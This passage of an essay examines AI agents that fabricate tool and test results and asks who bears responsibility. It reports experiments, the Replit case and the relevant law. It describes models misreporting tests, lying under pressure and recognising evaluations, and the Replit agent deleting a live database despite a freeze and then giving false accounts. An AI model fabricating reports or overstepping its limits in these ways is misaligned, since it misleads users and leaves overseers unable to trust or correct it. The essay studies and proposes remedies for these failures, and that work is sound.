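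Højmark and colleagues faced a version of this difficulty, since nobody knew how reward-seeking a real model was. They therefore checked their method on models that they or others had deliberately given particular dispositions. Redwood Research had trained one of these, a version of gpt-oss-120b, to exploit its rewards. On one coding feature, its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. On short Python tasks, models trained to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership each sided most with the authority they were trained to favour. These results support the method, although a tendency trained on purpose may be easier to detect than one that develops by itself.

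A related mistake is to treat a strategy as the model's own invention when it came from the prompt or the training data. Andon Labs told the vending machine model in its prompt that it would be judged only on its bank balance and should do whatever maximised profit. Anthropic isn't sure how much this wording mattered, but the wording could have suggested to the model that it should play a ruthless trader.

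Training documents can supply a strategy less visibly. Researchers trained a version of Claude on fictional documents that attributed a set of odd biases to AI systems, then rewarded it for showing some of them. It began to show the others as well. An internal feature for these biases was active in all 100 short test conversations formatted as a human talking to an assistant, but in only one of 100 when the same text appeared without that format. The model had learned a description of how assistants behave and applied it to its own Assistant. Similarly, a network trained on many accounts of AI agents faking their test results might produce an Assistant that fakes them.

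A report can be deliberate even if someone else devised the strategy behind it. An employee who reads a customer a sales script he knows is false is lying, even though someone else wrote it. But where the strategy came from affects what we can conclude about the model. If false reports stop when the operator removes one sentence from the prompt, that sentence is part of the explanation, and the reports are poor evidence that the model has a general aim of deceiving people.

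### Asking the model for the truth

Researchers can also try to get the model that made the false statement to tell the truth, which is called honesty elicitation. Ideally, this would make the model truthful to the best of its own knowledge. Of the several techniques Anthropic tested, training on general examples that discourage deception, combined with prompts that encourage honesty, worked best. Anthropic counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive.

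If $M$ claimed that 42 tests passed, you could give $M_H$ the transcript up to that claim. If $M_H$ writes that no tests ran, the transcript contained enough information for an honest report, so missing information doesn't excuse $M$'s claim. That would support a finding of at least negligence. It wouldn't prove that $M$ lied, because the extra training may have taught $M_H$ to check the transcript when $M$ never did.

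A benchmark that only checks whether statements are true would miss this distinction. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy, which it defines as the correctness of a model's beliefs. It found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that most leading models of the time had a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. If the same holds for test reports, a more capable agent will make fewer honest mistakes about its tests but may be no more willing to admit skipping them.

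Some of the most informative results come from models that give false answers on censored topics, because nobody had to ask them to act as liars. Researchers wrote 90 questions on such topics and tried to get true answers from two Qwen3 models. One of the most effective methods was to remove the chat format, so that the network just continued the text. The network could supply facts that the Assistant had withheld or misstated, so ignorance does not easily explain the Assistant's answers. When the researchers asked a censored model to judge its own answers, it detected the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did.

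The model can check a test report only against the transcript. Asking it to judge its own report should therefore work best in Cases 2 and 3, because the forged line in Case 1 might mislead it again.

The question also has to be neutral. "Did you really run those tests?" implies that something is wrong, and a model that tends to agree with users may say it invented a result that was real. A better method is to open a new conversation, show the model several transcripts, some with real test runs and some without, and ask whether the tests ran in each. Even then, a correct answer shows only that the model can tell the difference when asked. It might not have done so when it wrote the report, just as Opus 4.6 seems to have recognised its error only after making it.

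### Four tests of a false report

An investigator who finds a false "42 passed" can combine these methods. She can vary what the model believes about its rewards and change the harness so that it runs every call and returns a clear result. She can also look for internal signs that the model registered the true result, or the lack of one, before it began the report, and ask the model a neutral question afterwards.

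No single test is decisive, and the model may behave better because it realises that someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 could tell which of two conversations was an evaluation 80% of the time, although it mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. The tests are most convincing when several agree and the investigator repeats them on transcripts from real use.

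| Test | Result that suggests improvisation | Result that suggests deliberate misreporting | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incentives:** change what the model believes its grader rewards | False reports are about equally common whatever the model believes | False reports become more common when the model believes that a reported pass earns reward, and rarer when it believes that an admission does | A fixed habit learned from past rewards may not respond to new beliefs |
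| **Harness:** run every call, stop the model from writing results and return clear errors | False reports mostly disappear once real results reach the model | The model still reports 42 passes with a clear failure in front of it | The model may be following a strong expectation, as Opus 4.6 did with 491 |
| **Internal representation:** look for signs of the true result before the report begins | Nothing shows that the model registered the missing or failed test, or signs appear only after the false words | The model registers that the test failed or never ran, and this influences its choice to report a pass | A "deception" feature may respond to the subject of the text |
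| **Neutral question:** ask in a new conversation whether the tests ran | The model gives inconsistent answers or accepts the false report as true | The model reliably answers that no tests ran, and the other tests show that it had this information when it wrote the report | The model may have checked the transcript for the first time when asked |

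## What the developer and the operator could have prevented

An investigator may never learn whether a model improvised a false test result such as "42 passed" or fabricated it deliberately. A user who released broken software because of that result can still ask whether the developer or the operator could have prevented the fabrication, and if neither could have, there may be nobody to blame.

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) discusses that possibility. It relies on the usual conditions for blame, which are knowledge and control. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets both. The user can learn from the manual what the machine will do, which gives her control over it. If you burn down your house while using a candle properly, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

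Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The elevator had changed its own settings since it left the factory, so the manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a growing class of harms for which it would be unjust to blame anyone.

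### Foreseeing the kind of mistake

As with the elevator's delay, nobody at either company decided that the model should fabricate a test result. But the elevator kept learning after its sale, while a deployed language model usually doesn't, so the developer could test the same network that later writes the false report. Short tests can miss behaviour that long or unusual transcripts bring out, but developers and operators can test long transcripts too.

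Matthias also argues that people often can't supervise these machines, because the machines work too fast or have more information than they do. His examples include a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist to check it. Checking whether a test suite ran doesn't require that kind of expertise, because a short program can search the log for the test command and compare the command's output with the model's report.

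The hardest part of Matthias's argument to answer is about statistics. A manufacturer may know that 97% of its elevators run close to their best, but he argues that this doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. He is right that nobody can predict which run will produce a false report, but people can have a duty to prevent an accident they can't specifically predict. We expect a shopkeeper to mop a wet floor even though she doesn't know which customer will slip.

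Two tests apply to each company. The *foreseeability test* is whether it knew, or should have known, that this kind of false report was likely enough to guard against. The *control test* is whether it could have prevented or caught the report with reasonable effort and expense. The answers depend on the date, because an operator who deployed an agent in 2023 had much less evidence of the risk than one who deploys an agent now.

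### Why the Assistant doesn't fill the gap

If no person had enough control, perhaps the agent did. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, considers this using the philosophers List and Pettit's account of agency, in which an agent represents how things are, has goals, and acts to achieve them. Dai calls this *mechanistic* agency and accepts that a language model might have it. To hold an agent responsible, List and Pettit also require that it face a choice between right and wrong, understand enough to judge the options, and have the control to choose between them.

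Dai grants that a model might meet these conditions when it chooses between two pieces of text. A false test report is that kind of choice, since the Assistant could have written that no tests ran. Dai mainly doubts whether a model controls anything beyond its text. This doubt is weaker for an agent, because the harness turns some of the agent's text into actions.

Dai's objection about scale is harder to answer. A model that controls only what it writes can be responsible only for single outputs, not for patterns of harm across many. If agents misreport one failed tool call in seven, no Assistant in any one conversation chose that rate or can change it, but a developer or an operator can change it. Dai also sees no penalty that would hold a model responsible. People can improve the model, but then they, not the model, must decide what it should have done.

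Dai contrasts mechanistic agency with a *volitional* view, drawn from Charles Taylor, on which an agent must have purposes of its own. A computer counts as calculating a payroll because somebody uses it for that. If somebody else ran the same program to find digits of pi, the computer would count as calculating pi. On this view a language model isn't an agent, and Dai recommends examining the people and processes that produced it. Someone who rejects the volitional view can still accept that advice for patterns of false reports, while asking the Assistant to correct each report.

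### When the nearest person takes the blame

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human can absorb the blame and so protect the technology. Elish calls these people "operators", but she means pilots and technicians. Their counterpart here is the user, or an employee who has to approve the agent's work, and not the company that deployed the agent.

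One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot stopped working, and the pilots mishandled a stall they could have recovered from. American news reports focused on the pilots. Further down, they mentioned that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on that aircraft.

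Elish's counterexample is closer to a fabricated tool result. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 sometimes delivered a dose while displaying an error indicating that it hadn't. Technicians who believed the display gave the patient more radiation. In this case, the blame went to the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and that investigators had spent months studying the causes before the accidents became public.

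A user who sees only the agent's final report is in the technicians' position. If she can open a log of several thousand lines, she is more like the pilots, because she has the facts in a form that is hard to use under pressure. Telling her to "always review the agent's work" does not give her the time or the skill to do it. An operator that has one engineer approve hundreds of agent reports a day has arranged for her to take the blame when one of them is false. She bears some responsibility if the product clearly displays "no tests ran" and she releases the software anyway.

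### What training pays for

The developer's strongest control is over what training rewards. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, and they compare language models to students who guess at hard exam questions. If a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score zero, a model loses nothing by guessing.

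A penalty changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an admission earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. A guess with probability $p$ of being right is then worth

$$p - c(1-p),$$

which is positive only when $p > c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. With no penalty, it should answer however unsure it is.

Kalai and colleagues want the people who run the leading benchmarks to change how they score them. They argue that adding separate tests for hallucination wouldn't be enough, because guessing would still raise models' scores on the benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards. This gives a developer a partial excuse, since it can't rescore those benchmarks alone and may look worse than its rivals if its models express more uncertainty. But the developer can choose how to score its models' answers during training.

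The theory fits factual guesses better than false test reports. A model may be unsure when somebody was born, but it doesn't have to guess whether it called the test runner, because the transcript contains the answer. Rewarded guessing could explain why a model predicts that its fix will work, or even why it supplies the number 42. To explain why it says "I ran the tests", we also have to suppose that training rewarded claims about checks that never took place.

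Transluce's suggested causes for o3's false claims come closer to this. One was outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the correct final answer. It doesn't reward a model for admitting that it can't solve a problem or lacks the tool for it, and it doesn't penalise a false account of how the model reached a correct answer. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini with large-scale reinforcement learning, according to their system card. That doesn't show that the training caused the false claims, and Transluce offered its explanation as a hypothesis.

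Transluce also suggested that o3's lack of access to its earlier reasoning may have contributed. OpenAI removed the reasoning from previous turns before the model wrote its next one. If a user asked how o3 had reached an answer two messages ago, the model no longer had the reasoning that produced it, and could either say so or make up a plausible account. This might better explain why o3 defended its false claims so elaborately than why it made them.

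Removing reasoning could matter more for agents. The system card describes models that use tools while reasoning, for example to run Python. If a product discarded those tool calls along with the reasoning around them, the Assistant would lose its best evidence of what it had run. If a user then asked "Did you really run that?", the Assistant would have to answer without the records that someone else had deleted. A developer could prevent this by keeping a short list of completed calls in the transcript, or by telling the model that part of its record is missing.

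Grading poses a related problem. As Halstead and Westover explain, OpenAI's deliberative alignment first trains a model on examples of reasoning about the company's written rules, then uses reinforcement learning, with a reward model that scores each answer against one part of those rules. Developers have good reason to hide the model's reasoning from the reward model, as they do here, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to conceal its plans. But a tool log isn't part of that reasoning, so a developer could show the grader which commands ran and penalise claims that the log contradicts.

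By late 2025, developers had good reason to expect this kind of fabrication. Transluce had published its tests of o3, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* was written by four people, three of whom worked at OpenAI. But no training method has been shown to eliminate fabrication, so a false report doesn't by itself prove that the developer was careless. A better measure of the developer's care is whether its graders could distinguish a real test run from an invented one.

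### When the developer publishes the defect

If a developer knows that its model misreports tool results and says so publicly, Matthias's account of the manual suggests that some control, and with it some responsibility, should move to the operator, who can now plan for the problem. He also allows that an elevator manufacturer who couldn't predict a particular delay might still be responsible for selling the machine without properly advertising its dangers.

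How much responsibility a warning shifts to the operator depends on what it covers. OpenAI's system card for o3 reported results on PersonQA, which the company described as an evaluation designed to elicit hallucinations (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*). An operator who read it would have learned to distrust o3's facts, but might not have thought to check whether the tests it reported had run. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 was more useful here because it described the model misreporting tool outputs and gave an example.

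Publishing that a model fabricates tool results also proves that the developer knew about the problem. Airbus's knowledge of the faulty sensors didn't help the pilots of Flight 447, and it makes the company's slowness to replace the sensors harder to excuse. A developer that discloses the flaw is being honest, but it is still releasing a flawed product, like a manufacturer that sells candles with a warning that one in fifty explodes.

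Publishing a defect should not simply add to the developer's blame, because developers would then do better to keep quiet. A developer that conceals a defect is at fault for the concealment as well as the defect. Publishing it avoids the first fault, but the developer still has to fix what it reasonably can. The warning also has to reach the person who relies on the model's report. Users rarely read system cards, so an operator that has read one should pass the warning on to them.

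### A remedy that costs a few lines

The strongest evidence about the operator comes from the experiment by Sethi and colleagues in which Gemini 2.5 Flash called tools that returned nothing usable. The test items covered 16 invented internal systems, such as a bank, a warehouse and a hospital laboratory, and eight ways for a tool to fail. Each question asked for an exact value that only the tool could supply, such as an account balance, and the tool gave the same useless response each time the model retried.

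The main analysis left out 336 of the 1,024 items because the automated judge tended to mark a model as making excuses when it truthfully said the tool couldn't answer. Of the responses to the remaining 688 items, 97 (14.10%) were dishonest, but the rate differed sharply between the types of failure, each of which had 86 items.

| What the tool returned | Marked as | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
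| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the field requested | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

So the rate an operator should expect depends on how its tools fail. Leaving out the two marked errors raises the average from 14.1% to 18.8%. If most of an operator's tools report their errors properly, its rate could be far lower.

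The 45.3% probably overstates the danger to users. Sethi and colleagues count a response as fabrication if the model passes on the useless content as the answer, and few customers would be fooled by a balance of "[REDACTED]". An invented balance of $4,182.30 or an invented count of 42 passes is much worse, because users can't tell from the wording that it was invented.

Operators' instructions contributed to the problem. The operator-style prompt in the experiment told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. This assumes that the tool has returned a value, though the instruction sounds sensible. Without it, the dishonest rate was 10.17%. Fabrication also rose with the instruction in all three other models tested, by between 6 and 17 percentage points.

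Many operators don't write these instructions from scratch. They start from a framework, a ready-made harness that includes a prompt. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine such frameworks and found that none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails. They tested three of these prompts. With the Smolagents prompt, 12.06% of responses were dishonest in the same live setting as the main experiment. The rates were 24.67% for CrewAI and 13.41% for LlamaIndex, but those tests used a different protocol, which replayed the failed call in a single turn and covered all the items. The CrewAI and LlamaIndex rates can be compared with each other, but CrewAI's rate doesn't show that its prompt is nearly twice as bad as the one in the main experiment.

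The remedy was an added instruction that gave the model an alternative to making up a result. Sethi and colleagues describe it as a single sentence, though it runs to a few lines. It requires the model to begin with a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED, and it lists the kinds of result that count as failures. Dishonest responses fell from 97 to 6 (0.87%), with 92 items improving and one getting worse.

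Only telling the model to check the result helped less. The rate was 6.54% when the researchers added such an instruction without naming a failure state, and 4.51% when they replaced the original instruction with it. They infer that the model needed an approved way to report failure. The status line also lets the harness catch errors by rejecting any answer without it. The model fabricated in nearly half of the responses that left the line out, while its answers were honest more than 99% of the time when it declared a failure.

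If an operator's tools returned 2,000 unusable results a month, in the same mixture as in the experiment, the added lines would reduce the dishonest answers from about 282 to 17 and make each response a few words longer. An operator who knows this seems to have no good reason not to try them.

The remedy is worth testing first. The main experiment used one model, now old, with simulated tools. A larger Gemini model judged the answers, and the researchers validated its judgments on only 30 examples, labelled by one person. Every item contained a failed result, so the experiment can't show how often the added lines would make a model reject a good one. The remedy was also less effective with the frameworks' own prompts. With CrewAI's, it still reduced dishonest responses from 28.29% to 6.09% in the eight domains the researchers had held back for testing.

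### When the bad result looks good

A status line works only if the model notices that something is wrong. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested harder cases. They gave agents 30 multi-step tasks using real files, databases and commands in a closed environment, then made one of the tools fail. Every task had another route to the right answer. Four agents recovered and answered correctly in 45.6% of 2,100 such runs, gave a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%, and reported failure or gave no result in the rest.

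DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of its runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0% and the smaller of two Llama models in 25.9%. But the tool's output mattered more than the choice of model. The agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned part of the data and looked as if it had succeeded, and in 15.3% when the operating system denied them access to a file.

To check that the content of the result made the difference, Kaynar and colleagues made the same call fail at the same point in different ways. The agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after a plain refusal. They rarely repeated a call that had returned partial data. Instead, they accepted the bad data when they first saw it and built on it, which the researchers call "silent ingestion".

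In one example, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their total, $32,000, as the total for the whole table. The correct total was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this fabrication, but the agent added up the rows correctly and its mistake was to assume the table was complete. A human analyst could easily make the same mistake, and the best person to prevent it is whoever built a tool that returns half a table without a warning.

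This also explains an apparent conflict between the two studies. Sethi and colleagues found that cut-off responses were the least dangerous silent failure, while Kaynar and colleagues found that partial data was the most dangerous. In the first study, the response ended before the value the user wanted, so the gap was obvious, but in the second, nothing showed that rows were missing.

The studies' results also differ for errors that a tool reports. Dishonesty fell to zero in the simpler experiment, but Kaynar's agents still fabricated after explicit refusals. Their tasks gave them other places to look, so they had more chances to find wrong information and present it as the answer. An operator shouldn't rely on clear error messages alone to prevent fabrication by an agent that works on its own for many steps.

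It also shouldn't expect much from an instruction to be honest. When Kaynar and colleagues added a clause telling the agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, fabrication fell only from 17.3% to 13.7%. The clause helped most after explicit errors. After partial data, the rate was 40% with the clause and 38% without it. An agent can follow the instruction and still give a wrong answer if it hasn't noticed the problem.

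A second, stronger model that supervised the agent did better. It stepped in after errors, and a program checked whether the figures in the final answer appeared in any tool output. Together they reduced fabrication to 10.8% and raised correct answers to 56.3%, but the supervisor made more than six extra model calls per run. This protection helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only to 32.1%, because there was usually no error to trigger the supervisor and the wrong totals were calculated from real rows.

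For test reports, a better option than any of these is for the operator to have the harness show the user the test runner's own output beside the Assistant's report, and display "no test run recorded" when there is none. The user then doesn't rely on the model for the result. In Cases 1 and 2 the harness has no record of a run, and in Case 3 its record is blank. The model might still write that 42 tests passed, but the user would see the contradiction on the same screen.

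### What a cheap remedy does to the blame

An operator is clearly at fault for false reports if it knew its tools could fail silently and knew of an easy fix but did nothing. An operator that deployed its agent before these experiments were published can't be blamed for not using their exact wording. But programmers were checking for empty results long before language models existed, and marking a blank result as "ok" was already poor tool design.

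The operator's fault doesn't reduce the developer's by the same amount, because blame isn't a fixed quantity that the parties divide. If a shopkeeper leaves the floor wet and a cleaner removes the warning sign, each can be fully at fault. A remedy that works by changing the prompt shows that the operator could have prevented the harm, but not that the operator was its only cause. The model wrote the false number, and Gurram found that models in the same harness differ greatly in how often they fabricate results.

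The company that publishes the framework may share the fault. An operator's fix may protect only a dozen customers, while a few lines added to the framework's default prompt could reach thousands of operators. If the framework includes no instruction for failed tools, each operator has to discover the problem separately.

Some false reports would still occur even if everyone took reasonable care. The six dishonest answers that remained despite the added lines are the sort of case Matthias had in mind, provided that the developer had also trained the model sensibly and the tools reported their errors. So a real responsibility gap exists, but it covers only a small part of all fabrications. A company can't claim that its own case falls in the gap until it has taken these precautions.

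### When one company plays both parts

For many coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, the same company trains the model and builds the harness, so it can't blame another company for the missing stop sequence or the model's behavior. It can also find the fault more easily, because it can train the model in the harness customers will use and inspect both when something goes wrong.

Anthropic's change to how Claude Code handles cancelled tool calls illustrates the control a company has when it owns both the model and the harness. An outside operator who suspected the model was at fault could only have complained or switched models. A company that owns both can repair the harness this week and the training in the next model, so it is harder for it to avoid responsibility under the control test by pointing to the difficulty of either repair alone.

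A user who connects her own database or test runner to a coding agent supplies part of the system, and so becomes an operator in a small way. Her test runner may fail without an error message, and the company that provides the agent couldn't have known about that particular script. But it could have foreseen that some customers' tools would fail silently, and designed the harness to flag a blank result.

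At the other extreme, a developer may release a model's weights for anyone to download. It then can't see which harnesses people use or add a stop sequence to them. It controls only the model's training and documentation, so operators bear more of the responsibility for preventing false reports. The developer should still tell them which format the model expects and what happens if nothing stops the model after a tool call.

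### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software executives, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to freeze the code and change nothing without permission, but it ran a command that erased the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

Besides deleting the database, which isn't a fabricated tool result, the agent misreported several things. It told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back the database, but he tried it and it worked. In other posts he complained that the agent had covered up faults with invented data and false reports, and had lied about its unit tests (small tests of individual parts of a program). He also said that it had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

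The claim about unit tests is closest to the running example. It was Case 2 if the agent had run no tests, and similar to Case 3 if the agent had run them and misreported the outcome. Lemkin's posts don't show which happened. The claim about the rollback may have been a bad guess about Replit's product rather than a report of something the agent had tried. All of this comes from Lemkin's account, though he posted screenshots of the agent's replies.

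Replit was the operator. It built the harness, hosted the database and sold the service, but used other developers' language models. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted responsibility on the company's behalf within days. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and something that "should never be possible", and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

Replit could have foreseen the deletion and prevented it. Any software company can foresee that an agent able to erase a live database will sometimes do so by mistake, and engineers have long kept a separate database for development to prevent this. Masad announced that Replit had begun separating the two automatically. Since Replit could start so quickly, it probably could have done so earlier.

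The false reports are more complicated. Masad said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents and that Replit would now make it search them. That might well prevent another false claim about rollbacks. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code. Neither change would catch a false claim about unit tests. Replit could have foreseen such claims by July 2025, three months after Transluce's report on o3, and its harness had the record needed to check them.

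The model's developer also bears some responsibility if training left the model inclined to ignore a code freeze or invent a test result. But outsiders couldn't tell from the public account how much of the behavior came from the model and how much from Replit's prompts and tools.

The agent confessed to Lemkin that it had panicked when database queries came back empty, and news reports repeated this widely. The Assistant's explanations of its own behaviour are unreliable, so the panic may be fictional, as the 4,000 people were. It also made a better story than a missing barrier between two databases. Elish, drawing on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, lists the habit of blaming the computer as an obstacle to accountability, and people fall into that habit more easily when the computer apologises.

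Other people blamed Lemkin for trusting an agent with live data. He had some control, since he could have kept his own backup. But he had given the agent a clear instruction, Replit sold its product to people who don't write code, and the agent had told him that his only remedy wouldn't work. If he had believed it, he might have lost the data permanently.

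## How the law treats the defence that the AI did it

Replit's chief executive accepted responsibility for the deleted database, but another company might have argued that it owed nothing because its agent had acted on its own. Courts, however, hear claims only against legal persons, which are human beings and organisations, such as companies, that can hold rights and duties. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, points out that AI systems have no legal personality. Nobody can sue or prosecute them, so a claimant has to find a person or company to hold accountable.

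The dispute over the simulator view therefore does not affect who the defendant is. The law treats the predictor as software and the Assistant as something the software does. A court might still hear evidence about how a model came to write "42 passed", but only to decide what the developer or operator should have done about it.

The paper does accept that "liability gaps" could arise. In its example, a household robot injures an infant after passing an enormous number of safety tests. The makers could argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the injury. According to the paper, that argument is difficult because even a very small risk can be foreseeable in negligence law, and the claimant doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted how the injury would happen. But the makers might still escape liability if they had taken all reasonable precautions, because they would not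 have breached a duty. The paper doesn't assume that this would be a flaw in the law, since people and companies also cause harm for which nobody is liable.

### The airline and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline came close to blaming its software. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.

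Air Canada told the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission." He wrote that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

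Moffatt won a claim of negligent misrepresentation. This required showing that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Rivers awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

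The chatbot's message linked to a page with the correct policy, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found it there. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. An operator might get a similar answer if it argued that a user should have checked the agent's report against the log.

The *Moffatt* ruling offers limited guidance on agents. According to Lerners LLP's *It was my chatbot, not me*, the tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, and its decisions don't bind the courts. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't establish that a language model wrote the answer. The chatbot used no tools and made no claim about its own actions. It misstated a written policy that the airline could have checked the answer against. Nobody can check an agent's report of "42 passed" before the agent is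 deployed, because the test run it describes hasn't happened yet.

### Statements that belong to a company

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce addressed that difference under English law in a legal statement on liability for harm caused by AI. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* describes the taskforce as an industry-led initiative that promotes the use of English law. Its statements aren't legislation, though courts and practitioners have widely cited the earlier ones.

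According to *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, a company may be liable for a chatbot's false statements if it presents the chatbot as speaking on its behalf. Someone who merely passes on text as AI output, without knowing or believing anything about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. So an operator that advertises "our agent tests your code" is more likely to be liable than one that labels each report as unverified.

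The taskforce suggests that a court deciding whether the company was negligent should look at the careless human decisions that allowed the false statement, such as design, testing and deployment decisions. For a fabricated test result, these would include leaving out a stop sequence or marking a blank result as "ok". A claimant can't hold the company liable for the agent in the way an employer is liable for a careless employee, because that rule applies only to wrongs committed by persons.

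The taskforce also thinks developers or deployers are "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI system causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), another firm's summary, adds that developers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A developer could use this as a defence when an operator has connected its general-purpose model to unusual tools. The defence is weaker for a model sold for coding, because running tests is one of its ordinary uses.

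Deceit is a separate wrong and much harder to prove. Freshfields quotes the taskforce as saying that a developer or user commits it through a chatbot only if they intended the false output, or were reckless about whether it was true, and also intended someone to believe it. The relevant state of mind is a human's. Even if researchers examined the network and proved that the model had registered a missing test and deliberately reported a false "42 passed", the operator wouldn't have committed deceit if nobody there knew or was reckless. Its managers might be reckless, though, if they had seen hundreds of such reports and kept telling customers to rely on them, even if the model was only improvising.

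The same problem can arise in criminal law. *AI and the Law* describes a hypothetical company whose AI system writes to investors without a human checking the messages. The system learns that more investors sign agreements when it makes false statements, so it makes them. English financial law makes it an offence to make such statements knowingly or recklessly in order to induce people to sign. The prosecution would have to prove that the company knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were, and what the system had learned would not by itself prove either.

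### The defence that California removed

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. The law firm Baker Botts says it took effect on 1 January 2026 and calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted."

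The section leaves every other defence in place. A defendant can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other person or organisation. The plaintiff must still prove her case, which in negligence means showing that the defendant failed to take ordinary care. The California Senate's analysis of *AB 316* lists this general duty under existing law.

The section's effect will depend on how courts separate the defence it bars from the ones it permits. An operator who can't argue that the agent invented the result by itself can still argue that nobody could have foreseen that this agent would invent a result, which relies on much the same facts. The foreseeability argument gets weaker as more research on fabricated tool results appears, whereas the barred defence would have been available however much the operator knew.

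A defendant could likewise present the simulator view as evidence about causes. An operator might explain that the network kept generating text past the end of its tool call and that the developer's training had made this likely. The operator would be blaming the developer rather than the AI, so the section allows the argument. The developer may reply that a stop sequence would have prevented the fabrication.

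The word "used" could also cover the person who received the false report. If a software company releases a broken program because its agent falsely reported that 42 tests passed, and a customer sues, the company can't defend itself by saying the agent did it, though it can argue that the operator and the developer were at fault.

Nothing in the section restricts it to the graver harms that the bill's sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, had in mind. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she referred to cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide."

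### Defective software in the European Union

Negligence depends on fault, so careful companies can escape it, but product liability applies even without fault. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends product liability to software. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date.

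Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the directive's preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect, so an agent that is safe but does poor work isn't defective in this sense.

According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so Matthias's elevator company could not defend itself by arguing that the elevator had changed its own settings. The preamble also says that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer couldn't avoid liability just by disclosing that its model misreports tool results.

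When an operator builds an agent on another company's model, the agent is the product and the model is a component. European Union law makes the operator liable if the agent is defective, and the developer is also liable if a defect in the model was the cause. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and the one that pays can seek a share from the other. The developer has a defence if it proves that the defect came from the operator's design. A missing stop sequence would be a strong example, though the operator could answer that a sound model would have ended its turn without one.

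The directive exempts a developer that gives away an open-source model outside any commercial activity, but an operator that builds a commercial product on that model can be liable for the model's defects too. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it can also be liable, because the directive treats that person as the manufacturer.

Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was on the market and under their control. This would now be hard to prove for fabricated tool results, because so much research on them has been published.

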